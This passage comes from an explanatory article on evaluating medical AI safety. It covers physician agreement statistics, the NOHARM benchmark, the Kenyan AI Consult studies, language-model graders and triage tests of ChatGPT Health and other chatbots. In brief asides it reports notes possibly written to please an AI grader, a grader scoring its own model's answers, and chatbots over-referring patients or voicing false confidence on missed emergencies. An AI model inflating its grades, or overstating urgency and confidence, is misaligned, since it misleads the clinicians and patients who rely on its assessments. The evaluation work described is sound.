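| Either of two readers | 91% | 2% | 4.4% | 3,300 |
| Both of two readers | 49% | 0.01% | 83% | 6,100 |
| All of three readers | 34% | 0.0001% | 99.7% | 8,700 |

Requiring both readers to agree adds little work, because the second has to read only the consultations the first flagged, about 65 of the 6,100. It would also reduce the number of consultations needed to detect a doubling of harmful advice from 360,000 per version to about 54,000.

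In practice, readers' mistakes are related. Suppose that 30% of the missed emergencies look harmless on the page because the patient left out a symptom, and that every reader overlooks those and recognizes all the others. A second reader then adds nothing, and sensitivity stays at 70% under every rule in the table. The readers would agree perfectly, so high agreement doesn't prove that a panel finds most of the harm.

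### How often physicians agree

Researchers usually report agreement as kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, corrected for chance. It is 0 when they agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The correction matters for rare harms. In the running example, a reviewer who never flagged anything would agree with a perfect reviewer on 99.9% of consultations, but kappa would be 0.

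The quality-improvement study at the Kenyan clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had two physicians independently rate the same 1,387 visits. Their kappa for whether a visit contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, depending on the kind of error, even though they had training, example ratings and regular sessions for questions. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance. The kappa of 0.22 for these errors means they agreed about 61% of the time.

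Two physicians who were each right 73% of the time and made unrelated mistakes would agree about that often. If reviewers were equally unreliable at spotting harmful advice that occurs once in 1,000 consultations, about 1 flag in 370 would be real. A missed emergency should be easier to recognize than a weak treatment plan, so that estimate is probably too pessimistic, but a false-flag rate of 1% looks optimistic.

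Wu and colleagues found much better agreement in NOHARM, their benchmark (a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method). Three physicians rated individual actions, such as ordering a particular blood test for a particular patient, on a nine-point scale. For 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, the three scores were within two points of each other. Judging one action at a time is probably easier than deciding whether a whole visit went wrong.

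### Rating the possible actions beforehand

Wu and colleagues built NOHARM because they doubt that reviewers who read samples of advice can reliably find rare severe failures or keep up with new models. In NOHARM, reviewers work on the cases, which developers can then use to test any number of systems.

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient. Physicians picked 100 of them, ten from each of ten specialties, and disguised the patients' details. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should not affect the right advice, such as an additional item in the medical history, which gave 1,000 variants. The team listed 4,249 actions that a physician might take across the 100 cases, and three physicians rated each action, giving 12,747 ratings.

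A score of 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a score of 1 means that taking it could. Wu and colleagues counted a harm as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. Otherwise they lowered it by one grade, for example to moderate. This rule prevents one alarmist rater from inflating the count of severe harms, but it also leaves out real cases. If each physician independently recognized 80% of the truly severe harms, all three would agree on only 51% of them, while at least two would agree on 90%.

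Even under this strict rule, the AI systems made errors with potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and most of these errors were omissions. For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary physician who did nothing. Doing nothing had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system was still safer than no advice.

These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary advice is dangerous, and Wu and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of clinical events. Physicians chose the cases for their clinical significance, and each case came with a list of about 42 actions, any of which could produce a severe error. The scoring was also strict, often counting an action as omitted when the answer implied it but didn't state it. Most of the patients had puzzling problems of low urgency, so the benchmark provides little evidence about missed emergencies. Testers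 can study those better by choosing emergency cases.

The 1,000 variants add less information than 1,000 new cases would, because results are similar across versions of the same case (intraclass correlation 0.5 to 0.85). With 11 versions of each case, the design effect is between 6 and 9.5, so the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. Even if a system made no severe errors on the 1,100 tasks, the upper bound on its severe error rate would be between 1.6% and 2.6%, at least 16 times the rate of harmful advice in the running example.

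### Reviewing a tool while clinicians use it

Three reviews of AI Consult show how much the result depends on who reads the advice and what they look for.

The clinics' own quality team audited 100 random consultations with the first version. One had too little documentation to judge. The team rated the advice in the other 99 as neutral or better and called none of it unsafe. In the review described earlier, physicians working with Agweyu and colleagues found harmful recommendations from the same version in 7.8% of 1,469 consultations. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 consultations is about 1 in 3,000.

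Sampling luck can't explain the difference, but the reviewers' different definitions of harm may. The physicians considered 78 of the 115 recommendations they judged harmful to be only minor safety concerns. If the clinics' team wouldn't have counted those as harmful, the rate falls to 2.5%, and an audit of 99 consultations would find no harmful recommendations about 8% of the time. The clinics' team also had a stake in the tool, and the tool may have changed between the reviews.

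Physicians in the larger review also judged that the advice followed local guidelines in 1,455 of the 1,469 consultations, or 99%. It didn't in the other 14, so it followed guidelines in at least 101 of the 115 consultations with harmful recommendations. A developer who measured only guideline compliance would have missed most of them.

Clinicians didn't reliably filter out harmful advice. They left their notes unchanged in 62% of consultations, yet 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) ended up in the final notes. The comparison is rough, because clinicians may have left many notes unchanged when the AI had little to add. But Agweyu and colleagues are also concerned that clinicians did not adopt harmful and beneficial suggestions equally.

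The quality-improvement study evaluated the second version by reviewing what clinicians did with and without the tool. OpenAI funded the study, which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. About half the clinicians had access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which visits involved the AI, rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. During the main part of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

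These reductions imply that, without the tool, the panel found a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%. *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that the unusually high error rates and a non-standard way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the benefit.

If physicians make the same random mistakes when rating both groups' records, the measured difference shrinks, so unreliable ratings alone would not create a benefit. A systematic difference between the records is more worrying. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. The panel also counted missing patient education and follow-up plans as errors, so a clinician who gave the same instructions as before but now wrote them down would appear to make fewer errors.

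Staff at the clinics also filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, but in three cases the tool had failed to prevent harm. In one of these, a pregnant patient received a drug that is unsafe in the first trimester. Two patients died. The tool had produced urgent alerts for both, but the clinicians treating one patient had no access to the tool, and nobody knows whether the clinician treating the other, an infant with low oxygen, saw the alerts.

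If staff had reported every harm, finding no AI-caused harm in the AI group's 20,589 visits would put the upper bound on the rate of such harm at about 1 in 6,900 visits. Staff surely didn't report every harm, because a clinician has to suspect that something went wrong before filing a report.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read 100,000 consultations in a few hours, so developers increasingly use one as the reviewer. They usually justify this by showing that the model agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other.

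NOHARM's automated grader passed that test. It checks whether an answer includes each action on the list. On 1,410 of these checks, its kappa with three physicians was 0.80, compared with 0.78 between the physicians. But the grader only has to recognize the actions in the text, because physicians had already decided which actions matter and how dangerous it is to leave them out.

In the quality-improvement study, two OpenAI models rated whole visits using the same form as the physicians. They also agreed with the physicians slightly better than the physicians agreed with each other, but their ratings showed a larger benefit. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% in o3's, compared with 13% in the physicians'. The researchers suggest one possible explanation, which is that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly, because AI Consult is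 itself a language model that assesses their notes. A grader can therefore agree with physicians on individual visits and still exaggerate the difference between two groups.

Agreement with physicians also doesn't show that the scoring instructions are sound. In IatroBench, the test of harmful omissions described earlier, one automated grader gave a clean score to 477 of the 551 answers in which another had found omission harm. Gringras attributes this to a rule in the grader's instructions that caps the omission score at 1, on a scale from 0 to 4, if an answer offers the user "at least one concrete, actionable path forward". Suggesting the emergency department is usually enough to meet this condition, even if the answer withholds what the patient asked for. The two physicians who used the same instructions mostly agreed with this grader (weighted kappa of 0.57 and 0.75), so replacing it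 with physicians would not have solved the problem.

If the more critical grader's scores were correct, the lenient grader had a sensitivity of only 13%. In the running example, a reviewer with that sensitivity would need about 22,000 consultations, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of catching one missed emergency. However, the critical grader's scores are also open to question, because it was Claude Opus, one of the six models tested, and so it scored its own answers.

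Reviewers who count only wrong statements would do even worse, because they would count a blank answer as safe. Among the 785 answers that the critical grader scored, GPT-5.2's had the lowest average harm from commission. But in the main test of 60 scenarios, 86 of GPT-5.2's 600 answers were blank, nearly all after the model used up the permitted length.

Combining several models can limit the effect of one model's bias. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) took 2,849 answers that a language model had written to medical questions, and had that model and four others score them for seven kinds of harm. They used the median score for each. One model's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, averaged about twice the panel's mean, while another's scores for false or incomplete information were less than half the panel's mean. The median keeps a single model from deciding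 the result, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the models share.

An automated grader may be most useful for choosing which consultations physicians read. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of safe ones. It would select about 5,100 of the 100,000 consultations in the running example, including 90 of the 100 missed emergencies. Physicians with 70% sensitivity would recognize 63 of those 90. If they read 5,100 random consultations instead, they would see about five missed emergencies and recognize three or four.

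This works only if the grader catches 90% of harmful answers. If it caught 13%, physicians would recognize about nine of every 100 harmful answers, and nobody would read the 87 that the grader missed. Developers can check the grader by having physicians read some of the answers it passed. But if the grader does catch 90%, only about 1 in 9,500 of those answers is harmful, so even reviewers who recognize every harmful answer would have to read about 28,500 to have a 95% chance of finding one.

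### Do better ratings mean healthier patients?

Reviewers judge what the advice could do without knowing whether the patient followed it, went to the hospital anyway or recovered without treatment. In the Kenyan review, the researchers found no injury caused by any of the 67 harmful recommendations in the final notes.

The quality-improvement study shows that ratings and outcomes can differ widely. The panel found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but about 96% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they felt better a week later. Only 39% of patients answered the call. Most patients in primary care recover whether or not the treatment was right. The share who didn't feel better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the later randomized trial at the same clinics, Agweyu and colleagues found higher ratings with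 the tool but no significant difference in treatment failure.

Researchers can test the link more directly by comparing ratings and outcomes for the same patients. In one comparison at the clinics, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate drug sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. The researchers think patients who wanted a drug and got one were more satisfied. If an AI persuaded clinicians to prescribe fewer unnecessary antibiotics, reviewers would rate the care more highly, but more patients might go elsewhere. The rating would be the better guide in that case, so the reviewers aren't always wrong when the two measures disagree.

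Reviewers who see only the notes also depend on what the clinician noticed and wrote down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a care plan and then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient independently, treated the patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was revised. Three academic physicians rated the plans for 59 of the patients from the written records alone.

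The academic physicians clearly preferred the revised plans, rating them less harmful in about 38% of comparisons and the originals less harmful in about 13%. They saw no difference in the rest. The physicians who had examined these 59 patients chose the revised plan in about 34% and the original in about 41%, a difference that chance could explain. Among all 450 patients with usable ratings, the treating physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and only about 1 percentage point fewer of the revised ones.

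Laboratory tests didn't show a clear benefit either. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anemia and urinary infections that came back negative. They didn't find more of the patients who had these conditions. But the health workers said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of consultations.

This is the best available evidence that reading the notes can make AI assistance look more useful than it is, but the researchers chose the 59 patients for their large or changed ratings of harm, not at random. The treating physicians' ratings are also opinions. Nobody used the health workers' plans to treat the patients, so the study can't show which plan would have led to better health.

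Patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure seem to account for much of the disagreement. The academic physicians expected more benefit from the additional care the AI recommended. Abaluck and colleagues think these more highly trained physicians may have understood the long-term risks better. The treating physicians, who had met the patients, may also have had good reason to doubt that more aggressive treatment would succeed.

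### Were the studies too small to show the benefit?

People who trust expert ratings can reply that the outcome studies were too short and too small. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes over years, so no benefit would appear within 14 days. The quality-improvement study had outcomes for fewer than 8,000 patients in each group. Suppose treatment errors caused every case in which a patient felt no better, and the tool prevented 13% of those cases. The share of such patients would fall from 4.3% to about 3.75%, and detecting that drop would take about 20,000 patients in each group. If treatment errors caused only half the cases, it would take about 84,000 in each group.

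So the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence against the ratings. The improvement the panel saw could be real and matter to patients, and these studies would probably have missed it. The same calculation applies to harm, so a developer who argues that a trial was too small to detect fewer treatment failures can't also cite it as evidence that the tool causes no rare injuries. Higher average ratings don't rule out rare injuries either, because an AI can improve thousands of ordinary treatment plans and still miss 1 emergency in 10.

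## Testing on emergencies and adversarial cases

In the running example, reviewers have to read about 3,000 consultations for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed emergency, because 99% of consultations contain no emergency to miss. Testers can skip those by writing the emergencies themselves and asking the AI about each one. If the AI misses 10% of emergencies, the chance that it gets all n independent cases right is 0.9^n, which falls below 5% at 29 cases.

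The table gives the numbers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss or, in the last column, at least one recognizable injury.

| Miss rate | Emergency cases to test | Random consultations to read | Patients to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 6,000 | 120,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 30,000 | 600,000 |

If the AI misses none of about 300 test cases, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. With the example's other values, that corresponds to 1 serious harm in 200,000 consultations. This test can be much smaller than a study of 600,000 patients because it measures only the miss rate. The testers have to assume how often emergencies occur, how many patients follow the advice, and how often a delay injures them.

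As with an outcome study, a fairly safe AI needs a larger test to pass reliably. In a test with 2,000 cases, it passes if it misses no more than 12, because the upper bound on its miss rate is then below 1%. An AI with a true miss rate of 0.5% has about a 79% chance of passing.

### Building an emergency case set

Testers first choose which emergencies to include. If they include each condition as often as it occurs in practice, the miss rate on the test set applies directly to practice. But suppose aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, accounts for 1% of emergencies. A set of 300 cases would then include three dissections, and an AI that got all three right could still miss up to 63% of dissections. Testers can instead write the same number of cases for every condition, then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. With 15 cases for each of 20 conditions, an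 AI that gets every case of one condition right has a miss rate of at most 18% for that condition, by the same calculation.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) combined nine kinds of psychiatric problem with nine kinds of risk, such as suicide or self-neglect, and used 28 of the 81 combinations. A language model wrote four cases for each of the 28, one at each level of urgency, and a psychiatrist checked all 112. *CARE-Bench* instead rebuilt 500 cases from existing medical dialogues and consultations. In many of them, the patient's story emerges over two or three messages, so the right response to the first message may be a question.

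Next, clinicians decide the right answer for each case. For the ChatGPT Health test, the three physicians agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.90). Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the psychiatric cases, with five to eight ratings per case, and two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time (kappa 0.50). Urgency may be harder to judge in psychiatry, but the three physicians also used the same guidelines, which may have raised their agreement.

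Errors in the answer key limit how low a miss rate the test can show. Suppose 5% of the 300 cases labeled as emergencies are not emergencies, and the AI correctly recommends less urgent care for them. Testers would count 15 misses and put the miss rate at 5%, even if the AI recognized every real emergency.

Testers can then turn ordinary cases into adversarial ones by adding something that might mislead the AI. In the ChatGPT Health test, some prompts included a friend or relative who played the symptoms down. This mattered in edge cases, for which the physicians had accepted two neighboring levels of urgency. The AI's recommendation differed from its baseline answer in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it. About half of all these changes were toward less urgent care. But only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses were less urgent than the physicians considered safe, so the remark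 mostly moved the AI from one acceptable answer to the other. The remark made no significant difference in cases with a single right answer.

A failure rate on adversarial cases doesn't apply directly to practice, because testers choose pressures they expect to cause failures. To estimate the effect on patients, they would also need to know how often real messages contain similar pressures.

The set also needs cases that aren't emergencies, because otherwise an AI that sent everyone to the hospital would get a perfect score. In the running example, an AI that catches every emergency but also sends 5% of the other patients to the hospital sends 5,950 people per 100,000 consultations, of whom 1,000 need to go.

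### Testing doses and interactions

A test for missed emergencies doesn't measure how often the AI gives dangerous doses, so doses need their own test cases. In the running example, 1% of the AI's answers about doses are dangerous, so about 300 independent dose questions give a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer. It is easier to decide whether a dose is right than how urgent a case is, because the approved prescribing information usually states a safe range.

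Testers can vary the details that change the safe dose, such as a child's weight, poor kidney function or a second medicine. They can also add pressure, for example by having a patient with a weekly methotrexate prescription insist that her doctor told her to take it every day. The set should also include questions that are dangerous to refuse, such as the IatroBench case of a patient who was running out of alprazolam.

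Drug interactions require more test cases because the number of possible pairs grows quickly. Fifty medicines form 1,225 pairs, and 200 form 19,900. Testers could start with pairs that pharmacists already consider dangerous, but the error rate on those pairs wouldn't apply to all questions about combining medicines.

The ChatGPT Health test included two patients with possible drug side effects, one who felt sick and lightheaded after starting a diuretic and one with signs of stomach bleeding after long use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Both asked how soon to see a doctor rather than what dose to take. Mount Sinai lists medication safety among the subjects for further research.

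### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports the Mount Sinai test described at the start. The test used 60 vignettes, or short written cases, based on 30 scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. Each vignette had 16 variants, which combined two options for each of four details (race, gender, a remark that played the symptoms down, and an obstacle to getting care), for a total of 960 prompts.

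Five researchers entered the prompts from January 9 to 11, 2026, within days of the product's launch. Every prompt began a new conversation and asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The prompt also told the AI to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

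ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency scale. Among cases with a single right answer, it was correct in 93% of those that could wait weeks and 77% of those that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It was correct in only 35% of the cases that could be managed at home and 48% of the emergencies. The remaining 52% of emergency responses told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and most news coverage led with that figure.

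### Four vignettes behind the 52%

In the published peer review, one reviewer noticed that only four of the 30 vignettes with a single right answer were emergencies. They came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Four vignettes with 16 variants each give 64 responses, so the 52% is 33 of 64.

Another 384 of the 960 responses came from scenarios in which both C and D were acceptable, including appendicitis and high potassium in a patient with kidney disease. Some of these patients might well have had emergencies, but the AI could choose the less urgent answer without being marked wrong.

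The table shows the results for each emergency, including four that Ramaswamy and colleagues added after the first round of review.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, symptoms only | Under-triaged, with measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke (added) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis (added) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis (added) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
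| Aortic dissection (added) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The asthma scenario accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In the second round, the same reviewer wrote that the AI "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times" if the variations don't affect its answers.

We can estimate how much this matters with the design effect used for the Kenyan trial, treating the variants of a vignette like an officer's patients. If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between the 16 variants, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.8 = 13, so the 64 responses count as about 5 independent ones. The counts in the table suggest a correlation of about 0.62, in which case the responses would count as about 6, but four vignettes are too few to estimate the correlation well.

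If the 64 responses were independent, the 95% interval for the miss rate would run from about 39% to 64%. With three misses in six independent cases, it runs from 12% to 88%. Both intervals apply only to emergencies like the ones tested, and no calculation can extend a result for asthma and ketoacidosis to heart attacks.

The variants are still useful for their original purpose, though they can't substitute for more emergencies. Because everything else in the case stays the same, researchers can attribute a change in the answer to the detail they varied, apart from chance variation between runs.

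### What the authors replied

Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the small number of emergencies made the rate imprecise, but argued that the failures were clear and could hurt patients. In one asthma response, the AI identified a warning sign but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In some ketoacidosis responses, it named the condition correctly but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

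The researchers also tested the four added emergencies, which ChatGPT Health recognized in all 128 responses. They concluded that it recognizes textbook emergencies but fails when a patient's condition is still developing into one. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is one asthma scenario and one ketoacidosis scenario, and ChatGPT Health got the ketoacidosis vignette without measurements right all 16 times. The researchers ran the added cases on January 27, so OpenAI may have changed the model since the earlier tests.

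Across all six scenarios, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%. Using this figure in the running example lowers the rate of serious harm from 1 in about 3,900 consultations to 1 in about 11,600. The AI's answers are the same in both calculations, and the rates differ only because of which emergencies the researchers chose to include.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the test on other grounds, telling Pulse Today that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model.

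### The same cases with a different answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined the first objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the 60 released vignettes, without the 16 variants, to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They kept the medical facts the same but changed how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer. When a model answered in ordinary prose, two other language models judged which of the four letters its advice matched.

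| Patient's message | AI's answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |

The emergencies are again the four asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. With the original prompts, the models missed 8 of 48, all from the asthma vignette without measurements. On the same versions, ChatGPT Health had missed one of four.

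All the misses behind the 50% were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the judges counted as "within 24 to 48 hours", so the figure is weaker confirmation of the original result than it looks. For ketoacidosis, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't measure them. The delay might be a few hours instead of two days. The probability that it causes serious harm should then be lower than the 10% in the running example. Testers therefore can't combine a miss rate from one format with a probability of harm that assumes a longer delay.

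A physician who reviewed some of these answers also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed to go to the emergency department immediately. If the physician is right, most of the original 33 misses were defensible advice. But this is one physician's opinion, and the three physicians who set the original answer relied on asthma guidelines.

Changing the answer format doesn't always move the result in the same direction. In a separate experiment with a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in prose. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly rather than through ChatGPT Health. They also generated new answers for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice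 from a change in how the judges scored it.

The correlation between variants also depended on the model. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants of each of the original asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes without measurements, while Claude Opus did so in 7 of 16 for asthma and 9 of 16 for ketoacidosis. For Claude Opus, the variants clearly provided more information than 16 copies of the same prompt would have.

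Some developers use models that output a probability for each level of urgency instead of prose. *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) reports tests of 16 such models. The best were right in 72.1% of 233 invented cases and agreed with an existing triage algorithm in 56.1% of 10,000 real ones. The drop doesn't prove that real cases are harder, because the algorithm makes mistakes too. With a 5% error margin, the best model could decide whether there was an emergency for about half of users, which would leave the rest for a fuller assessment.

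Results depend on the product as well as the format. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, ran the same 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature. It under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies, always on vignettes without measurements, and remarks that played symptoms down had no detectable effect. But it recommended too much care in 68% of the cases suitable for home care, about as often as ChatGPT Health. The 12.5% comes from the same four emergency vignettes, so it is also a very uncertain estimate of how often OpenEvidence misses emergencies.

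### Fifteen chatbots and 28 psychiatric emergencies

The psychiatric test had seven times as many emergency vignettes. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots the same 112 vignettes, 28 of which were emergencies. The chatbots under-triaged the emergency in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours.

The researchers' 95% interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%. It accounts for the similarity between results from the same chatbot or the same kind of case. If the 415 responses were independent, the interval would run only from about 3.5% to 8%. The wider interval is roughly what 60 independent responses would give. Adding more chatbots would not have narrowed it much, since they would all have been tested on the same 28 emergencies.

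To check the result, the researchers counted as emergencies only the cases that at least 75% of clinicians had rated that way, and the miss rate was 8.1%. When they asked for a one-sentence recommendation instead of a letter, the chatbots missed 3.8%, so the format mattered less here than for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases. The chatbots also answered consistently when the researchers repeated the same prompt, so running each case many times would have added little.

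Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care sooner than necessary. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate urgency more, which suggests that developers can lower the miss rate partly by making a chatbot more cautious with everyone.

The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 misses, so their confidence didn't help identify them. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health's confidence didn't predict whether its answer was right once they accounted for differences between vignettes.

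Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, paid for the clinicians' ratings, and two of the authors work there. The UK AI Security Institute funded the rest of the study.

### Have newer models improved?

The same study compared an older and a newer chatbot from each of four model families. The share of emergencies recognized rose by 7.1 points in one family and 4.2 in another, stayed the same in a third, and fell by 3.6 in the fourth. With 28 emergencies, 3.6 points is one case, so these differences can't show whether newer models are safer. To detect a fall in the miss rate from 10% to 5% with 80% power, testers would need about 430 independent emergencies per version, or fewer if both versions get the same cases.

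Tested models can also become unavailable within months. The researchers ran their main test in March 2026, but when they tried to repeat a few failed prompts in August, the service they had used no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4.

CARE-Bench, released in August 2026, tested 11 models on 269 messages that its developers had not used to develop prompts. GPT-5.5 classified each model's prose answer as requesting more information or as recommending management at home, nonurgent care or urgent care. Without special instructions, the models scored between 31 and 50 out of 100 on macro-F1, which averages performance across the four categories. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised the range to between 47 and 63.

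Even with that instruction, the models often recommended care too early. When the right response was to ask for missing information, only 33.5% of answers did. This suggests that single-message tests leave out a common kind of error. Only 51 of the 269 messages called for urgent care. Even if a model got all 51 right, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 6%, or higher because some messages came from the same case.

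### From the test back to patients

A set of cases rarely has the same mix of emergencies as real consultations, so testers have to weight each condition by its frequency. They can then apply the remaining steps of the earlier calculation to each condition and add up the results:

rate of serious harm = sum over all conditions of (frequency × miss rate × share who follow the advice × probability that the delay causes serious harm)

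Frequency here is the share of all consultations in which the patient has that condition. The ChatGPT Health results show how much frequency matters. The tool's miss rates were 87.5% for asthma (28 of 32), 15.6% for ketoacidosis (5 of 32) and zero for the four added emergencies. Suppose that emergencies make up 1% of consultations, the AI misses only asthma and ketoacidosis, and the last two values are 50% and 10% for every condition. The mixes in this table are invented.

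| Asthma's share of emergencies | Ketoacidosis's share | Weighted miss rate | Rate of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2.1% | 1 in 97,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 9.5% | 1 in 21,000 |
| 40% | 10% | 36.6% | 1 in 5,500 |

The zero miss rate for the other emergencies is uncertain because the 128 correct responses came from variants of only eight vignettes. If we count each vignette as one independent case, a perfect score on eight cases gives an upper bound of 31% on the miss rate. If the AI missed 31% of those emergencies, the weighted miss rate in the middle row would be 36% instead of 9.5%.

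The other steps may also differ between conditions. Someone with a sudden tearing pain in the chest may call an ambulance whatever a chatbot advises, while someone who wheezes every winter may be willing to wait. Delay is also more harmful in some conditions than in others. Suppose it seriously harms 40% of patients with a missed stroke but 5% of those with a missed asthma attack. If the two conditions are equally common and patients follow the advice equally often, missing one stroke in eight would seriously harm as many patients as missing every asthma attack.

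Testers should carry the uncertainty in each value through to the final rate. One simple method is to express it as a factor. For example, if emergencies make up 1% of consultations, give or take a factor of 3, the plausible range is 0.33% to 3%. Suppose the factor is also 3 for the harm from delay and 1.6 for the share of patients who follow the advice. A test with 30 misses in 300 independent cases gives a miss rate of 10% with a factor of about 1.4. If the four errors are unrelated and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is:

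e^√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.6)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 5.2

The rate of serious harm is then 1 in 20,000, with a range from about 1 in 105,000 to 1 in 3,800. If the testers used 3,000 cases instead of 300, the combined factor would fall only from 5.2 to 5.1. If they kept the 300 cases and clinicians read 10,000 random consultations to measure how often emergencies occur, the factor would fall to about 3.5. After the first few hundred independent cases, developers would learn more about the rate of harm by studying their users than by writing more cases.

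### When the frequencies are unknown

If testers don't know how common each emergency is, the weighted miss rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest rates for individual conditions, which were 0% and 87.5% for the six ChatGPT Health emergencies. Testers can still publish the result for each condition so that a helpline or chatbot company with better data can do the weighting.

A set of test cases can be useful even if it doesn't show how often each case occurs. If a new version misses strokes that the old one caught, the developer should fix it however rare strokes are. But nobody could tell from the test results how many patients the old version had injured.

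### When the cases don't resemble real messages

The ChatGPT Health vignettes gave exact symptoms in a fixed order, and half included measurements. The psychiatric messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. Real users may write one anxious sentence. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was lower with real users. Ranji attributes this partly to the models, which sometimes gave too much weight to a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms.

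Suppose 30% of patients with an emergency leave out an important symptom. If the AI misses half of these patients' emergencies and 10% of the others, it misses 22% overall. A test that used only complete descriptions would measure a miss rate of only 10%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rates are probably a minimum, because the AI had better information than real users provide. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a real chatbot can ask for the missing information. In their test, 60% of the prose answers made the decision to seek urgent care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. Testing only the first answer could therefore make the AI look better or worse than it is. They recommend conversations in which testers script the patient's replies in advance.

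A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health paper also pointed out that in an obvious emergency, many people will call an ambulance without asking a chatbot. The emergencies that reach the chatbot may therefore be less obvious than textbook cases, and the AI may miss more of them.

### When the set leaves out a type of failure

A case set can't measure failures on kinds of emergencies that nobody thought to include. Suppose an AI gets all 300 cases right, but 20% of real emergencies are kinds the set leaves out, and the AI misses half of those. Its true miss rate is at least 10%, ten times the upper bound calculated from the test.

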